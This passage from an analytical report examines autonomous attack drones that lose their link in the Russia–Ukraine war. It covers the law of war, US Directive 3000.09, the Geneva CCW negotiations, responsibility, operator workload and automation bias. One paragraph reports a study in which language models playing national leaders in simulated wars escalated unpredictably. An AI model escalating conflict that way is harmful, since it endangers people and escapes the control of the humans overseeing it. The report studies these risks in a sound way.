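Autonomy also lets one person supervise more drones, a representative of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics told reporters, according to Babych. Controlling drones by cable does not offer this advantage. The advantage would remain even without jamming, so jamming alone does not explain the interest in autonomy.

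Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a report that Ukraine has already tested ten drones that cut their own communications, searched for targets and struck without a human decision. The claim comes from one figure in Ukraine's defence industry, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. The technology for such a test exists, since a drone that can detect and track objects needs only a rule for choosing among them. Making that choice reliable is much harder, and one reported test does not show that anyone has done so.

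Sceptics of onboard autonomy can point out that armies keep buying and requesting links to human operators. The National Guard chose cables for most of its drones, and Russia paid thousands of dollars each for modems that keep a person in control. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes crews who steer the Zozulia, a heavy attack drone, by satellite internet from control rooms that can be anywhere in Ukraine. In August 2026 Ukraine was seeking permission to use Starlink for drones that would hunt missile launchers up to 200 km inside Russia, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 21, 2026* (2026). Ukraine would have needed that permission less if its drones could reliably find launchers on their own.

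ISW judged in June 2025 that the AI revolution had not arrived, before Ukraine recovered V2Us without modems and before the Hornet campaign. That judgement now looks too cautious about terminal guidance, which both armies use on a large scale. It looks more accurate for drones that carry out every stage alone, for which the evidence is still limited to a few wrecks, disputed incidents and one person's account of a test.

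The two sides of this debate disagree partly because they are describing different ranges. Over short distances, a cable gives the pilot a clear picture until impact, which makes autonomy less necessary. Farther away, satellite links and terminal guidance work well together: a person chooses the target, and the software takes over if the signal breaks. Full autonomy is most attractive when no link can survive, but how soon an army adopts it also depends on how many mistakes it will accept. An army needs far better software to hit one missile launcher than it does if it will accept a hit anywhere in a city.

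## Legal and ethical arguments about control when the link is lost

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, limits what an army may attack and how, so an army cannot decide for itself how many mistakes its drones may make. These limits apply whether or not a drone still has a link to its operator.

### Three duties and one truck

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States is not, but it accepts the basic principles as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

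The duty of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The treaty gives no formula for "excessive", so commanders must judge each case.

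The duty of precaution applies before and during an attack. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone finds an army truck full of ammunition on an empty road, and a commander approves a strike. As in the earlier example, the attack drone loses contact 20 kilometres from its target, 12 minutes before impact, and continues on its own. Five minutes later, a bus stops beside the truck and passengers get out.

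Suppose a commander approves a drone strike on a military truck on an empty road, and a bus pulls up beside the truck after the drone loses its link. The truck is still a lawful target under the rule of distinction, but the commander's proportionality assessment no longer holds because it assumed an empty road. With a working link, the operator would see the passengers and could wait for them to leave.

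### Who could still call off the strike

The operator cannot reach the attack drone, but the commander may know about the bus because the reconnaissance drone could still be sending video. The commander would then have to do whatever is feasible to stop the attack, such as trying another frequency, sending the order through a different relay or asking friendly air defences to shoot the attack drone down. If none of this works, the commander has probably not broken the duty to cancel, because the law does not require the impossible.

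Once the link is lost, the drone's software may be the only thing that can still stop the attack. It could follow a rule such as turning away if it detects people near the target. But a detector that misses small objects may miss a truck's passengers, and an enemy who learned the rule could protect trucks with dummies. People also have to write and approve the rule before take-off, so they have already made part of the decision whether to attack.

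If nobody sees the bus, the legal question is whether the commander considered, before launch, how likely the link was to fail and what could change before impact. Many lawful weapons, including artillery shells, cannot turn back, but a shell covers 20 kilometres in about a minute. If civilians arrive beside the truck at random, on average once an hour, the chance that they arrive during that minute is about 2%, compared with about 18% during the drone's 12 minutes. If the drone loses contact only for the last 14 seconds, the chance that they arrive while it is out of contact is 0.4%.

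The treaty does not specify how long an assessment remains valid. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute treated this as an open question in 2021.

### When the operator chooses only a type of target

The case is harder if the commander has approved "army trucks in this valley" and the drone has to find one. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) examines what the duty to verify a target requires in such cases. Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides the duty into four elements: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the object is legally a military objective, and establishing which particular object the weapon will strike.

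People can complete all four before launch for the truck on the empty road, but they cannot complete the last one for a truck that the drone has yet to find. Sari concludes that the duty applies to the actual object and so continues after launch, until the drone has identified it. This also affects proportionality, because nobody can weigh the harm around a truck before knowing which truck it is.

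According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, suggests that the operator must fully verify the target before launch and that nobody may delegate a legal assessment to a machine. If both positions are right, a drone that searches for its own targets can rarely comply. A defender of such drones would have to argue that software may do part of the verification, and then show that it does so well. In the earlier example of a search among 100 vehicles, just over half of the objects the detector identified as enemy vehicles were something else.

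### The Pentagon's directive

The best-known national policy is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version on 25 January 2023. Sari, who was still checking sources in August 2026, uses the 2023 version.

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

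Its most specific rule on lost links covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon is on an uncrewed vehicle and communication fails or degrades, it must not select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The rule allows the drone in the example to continue to the truck but not to switch to a second truck nearby, and it does not require the drone to detect the bus.

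Another provision of the directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or obtain further input from the operator. If the commander allowed five minutes without contact, the drone would therefore have to end its attack about 12 kilometres short of the truck. But the directive does not set the time limit, so a commander could allow 15 minutes instead.

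The main safeguard in American policy for weapons that select their own targets is a review by senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including certain defensive systems that an operator supervises. A drone that finds and attacks targets without a link can therefore comply with the policy if it passes the review and the people using it follow the law of war.

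The directive also requires tests in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies who use feasible countermeasures. Such tests are stricter than most of the field trials described earlier. The Pentagon has since halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing. The directive is department policy, so the department's leaders can change it without a vote in Congress.

### Russia's position and the Red Cross's

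Russia's delegate said at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control is important for compliance with the law, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said states should each decide the forms and methods of that control. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

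This statement is much vaguer about a lost link than the American directive. Russia could describe even a V2U without a modem as under human control if it counts choosing a search area and a list of target types as control.

The ICRC wants binding limits on autonomous weapons. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, circulated in August 2026, proposes a ban on those that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, since they would have to recognise wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians.

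The ICRC would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because their status does not change. A civilian bus, by contrast, becomes a military objective while it carries soldiers but may return to civilian use before the weapon arrives. This reasoning closely fits the problem of drones that lose their link.

That restriction would remove much of the danger that the target itself changes. It would not protect a bus that stops beside a tank. For that, the ICRC relies on other safeguards, including a ban on weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. The restriction would also have a military drawback, because an army could not send an autonomous drone after a civilian lorry carrying ammunition.

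### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Between 2024 and 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on elements of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (December 2025), a provisional draft, included several measures that would matter after a lost link. Under the draft, states should limit the duration, area and number of attacks that a weapon can carry out autonomously. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because either option would be enough, a state could use a timer,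 which works without a link, instead of a remote off switch.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the report's affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but states that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons.

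The group also had to settle which weapons it was discussing. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair said the group's description depends on what a weapon can do, not on its intended purpose. If soldiers pick out a particular enemy formation, they have determined the targets. If they enter only a category and the weapon selects targets within it, the weapon still counts as autonomous. By this test the V2U would count, while a Molniya that follows an object marked by its operator probably would not. The Hornet is a harder case if its software can choose targets but its crews never use that function.

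At the same session, Türkiye said the text should not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. This position is reasonable, since few weapons would meet such a requirement, but it does not settle how long a drone may fly without control before the attack depends on outdated information.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva that November and ended on the 21st after overnight negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and postponed the decision on whether that instrument will be binding.

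The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers the weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. In September, Austria had warned that another mandate for discussion alone would solve nothing. The new mandate requires the group to write an instrument, which goes further than discussion but falls short of what Austria wanted.

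Support for a treaty has grown quickly, though the published counts measure slightly different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes a joint statement from September 2025 by 42 countries that said they were ready to move towards negotiations. Human Rights Watch counted 76 a year later, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. In November, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, raised the count to 98. JURIST describes these as states "supporting or open to" such an instrument.

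The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are understandable, because the group has a firmer task than before but the states that opposed a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

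Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. This would not require Russian or American consent, but any resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined. Russia, the United States and China never joined the landmine treaty.

### Whether a network spreads responsibility too widely

Many people would have contributed to deaths at the bus stop, including the reconnaissance crew, the commander, the engineers who trained the detector and the company that supplied the link. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if programmers and commanders cannot control an autonomous weapon's behaviour, it may be unfair to hold any of them responsible. A network makes this problem worse, because each person can point to information or equipment that came from somebody else.

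The December draft says that states and individuals remain responsible, since nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This is fairly convincing for states, because Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces. Victims therefore need not identify the person whose mistake caused a violation.

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish because a war-crimes conviction normally requires intent or knowledge, and several people may each have made a small, honest mistake. The same problem arises when an ordinary shell hits the wrong house. An army can still discipline a commander who ignored a known fault, even if no court would convict.

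Networks also make it harder to gather evidence about a strike. Investigators would need to know what the drone's camera saw, when the link failed and who had approved the target. The Army's NGC2 prototype originally kept no log of what its users did, and NATO could not determine who had capped the speed of Ukraine's satellite terminals. If such a cap had cut a drone's link and the drone had then hit a bus, investigators might not have been able to establish even who cut the link. Removing "traceability" from the expert group's text therefore weakens the reply to Sparrow, because a rule that somebody is responsible has little effect if investigators cannot identify that person.

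### Whether one person can supervise many drones

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one operator can handle with a simple formula:

number of drones = 1 + (time a drone can go without attention ÷ time it needs from the operator)

If each drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator can handle seven. If jamming cuts the time alone to 20 seconds and raises the attention needed to 40, the same calculation gives 1.5, so the operator can properly handle only one.

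In the most relevant experiment, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them in flight. With 16 missiles, their performance fell significantly on three measures, and so did their awareness of the situation. Performance dropped once people were busy more than about 70% of the time. Better software has probably raised the number of missiles one person can supervise since then, but these participants did not have to deal with failing links.

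Averages also don't show the longest delays. Suppose a jammer switches off and 20 drones regain contact at once, each needing a 10-second decision from the same operator. The last drone waits more than three minutes, and at 100 kilometres an hour it flies more than five kilometres in that time.

Defenders of swarms reply that a person should supervise the group and leave the flying to software. The DARPA test in which one operator directed 130 real vehicles supports this for movement and searching, but much less for attack decisions, because the danger to civilians may differ from one target to the next.

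An army could give a person time to review each target by limiting how many drones attack at once. If a careful review takes 30 seconds, one person can approve two attacks a minute. But this limit would make a swarm less useful, partly because a swarm can overwhelm a defence by attacking all at once.

### Whether people defer to machine suggestions

A person who approves whatever the software proposes adds little protection. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine too much "automation bias". In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested it with students in a simulated cockpit, some of whom had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, its users missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students with only the ordinary instruments. When the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, users followed it about 65% of the time.

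Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) used a task closer to war, asking about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and letting them change their answers after advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public facing no real danger, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of experience than about how often a trained drone crew would make mistakes.

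In 2003 American Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system misclassified the aircraft as missiles. Investigators also found problems with identification equipment, training and procedures, so automation bias was at most part of the cause.

A counterargument is that people should sometimes defer to the model. If a model identifies 90% of vehicles correctly and a tired operator identifies 80%, an operator who overrules the model at every disagreement lowers accuracy to 80%. The operator improves on the model's accuracy only by recognising when it is likely to be wrong.

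A commander needs evidence to judge a strike, and a battlefield network may not deliver it. A short detection report comes without a picture, so the commander can do little except trust it or ignore it. If the target is a parked truck, it seems worth waiting a few seconds for a photograph the commander can check.

### Whether fast automated exchanges escalate

If two forces' drones return fire automatically within two seconds, they can exchange 30 shots in a minute, before a senior officer has understood what started the exchange. A false detection could then start a battle that neither government wanted. Losing the link adds another danger, because commanders can no longer order a drone to observe a ceasefire.

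Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND (2020) ran a war game in which the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas used many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. A single game can show how such escalation could happen, but not how likely it is.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) used language models to play every part in their games, so they could repeat them. The models chose diplomatic and military actions for eight simulated countries, and all five models tested showed some escalation that was hard to predict. But the models date from 2023 and acted as national leaders rather than drone controllers, so the study has little bearing on a swarm that returns fire.

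Erik Lin-Greenberg found contrary evidence in war games with national security professionals. Players who lost a drone retaliated less strongly than those who lost a crewed aircraft. Losing a machine gives leaders less reason to retaliate, which could slow a crisis. But his games involved remotely piloted drones, so they do not test what happens when machines return fire without human approval.

These findings are compatible, since drones may make leaders calmer about losses while automatic fire gives them less time to respond calmly. The danger is greatest between forces that are not yet fighting, such as patrols along a disputed border, because armies already at war have less room to escalate. Limits on time, area and number of shots would help in both situations. For example, a drone that stops attacking after ten minutes without contact can break a ceasefire for no more than ten minutes.

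### Whether onboard AI is more precise than a jammed weapon

The strongest humanitarian argument for autonomy starts with the fact that a jammed weapon can still do harm. Serhii Beskrestnov, for example, describes jammed drones that still hit Kyiv. A drone that could recognise its target might have hit a military site instead of a block of flats.

This argument is strong for terminal guidance. Suppose a jammed drone comes down at random within 300 metres of its target, a truck, and is deadly within 20 metres. It then has about a 0.4% chance of hitting the truck, and otherwise endangers whatever else is nearby. With tracking software, it would usually hit the truck.

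A drone that steers accurately into a truck is far more dangerous to passengers standing beside it than a jammed drone is. Accurate steering reduces harm only if the decision to attack is still right at the moment of impact, and tracking software does not check whether it is. Software that selects its own targets adds another source of error, because it can choose the wrong vehicle and steer accurately towards it.

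The argument also leaves out a third option, a drone that turns away or destroys itself over empty ground when it can no longer aim. An attacker who knows that a city is heavily jammed can foresee that a drone without this option will miss. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks with weapons that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, so the attacker probably cannot blame the jammer for where the drone comes down. The attacker can comply with that rule by using a drone with better onboard guidance or by not launching one.
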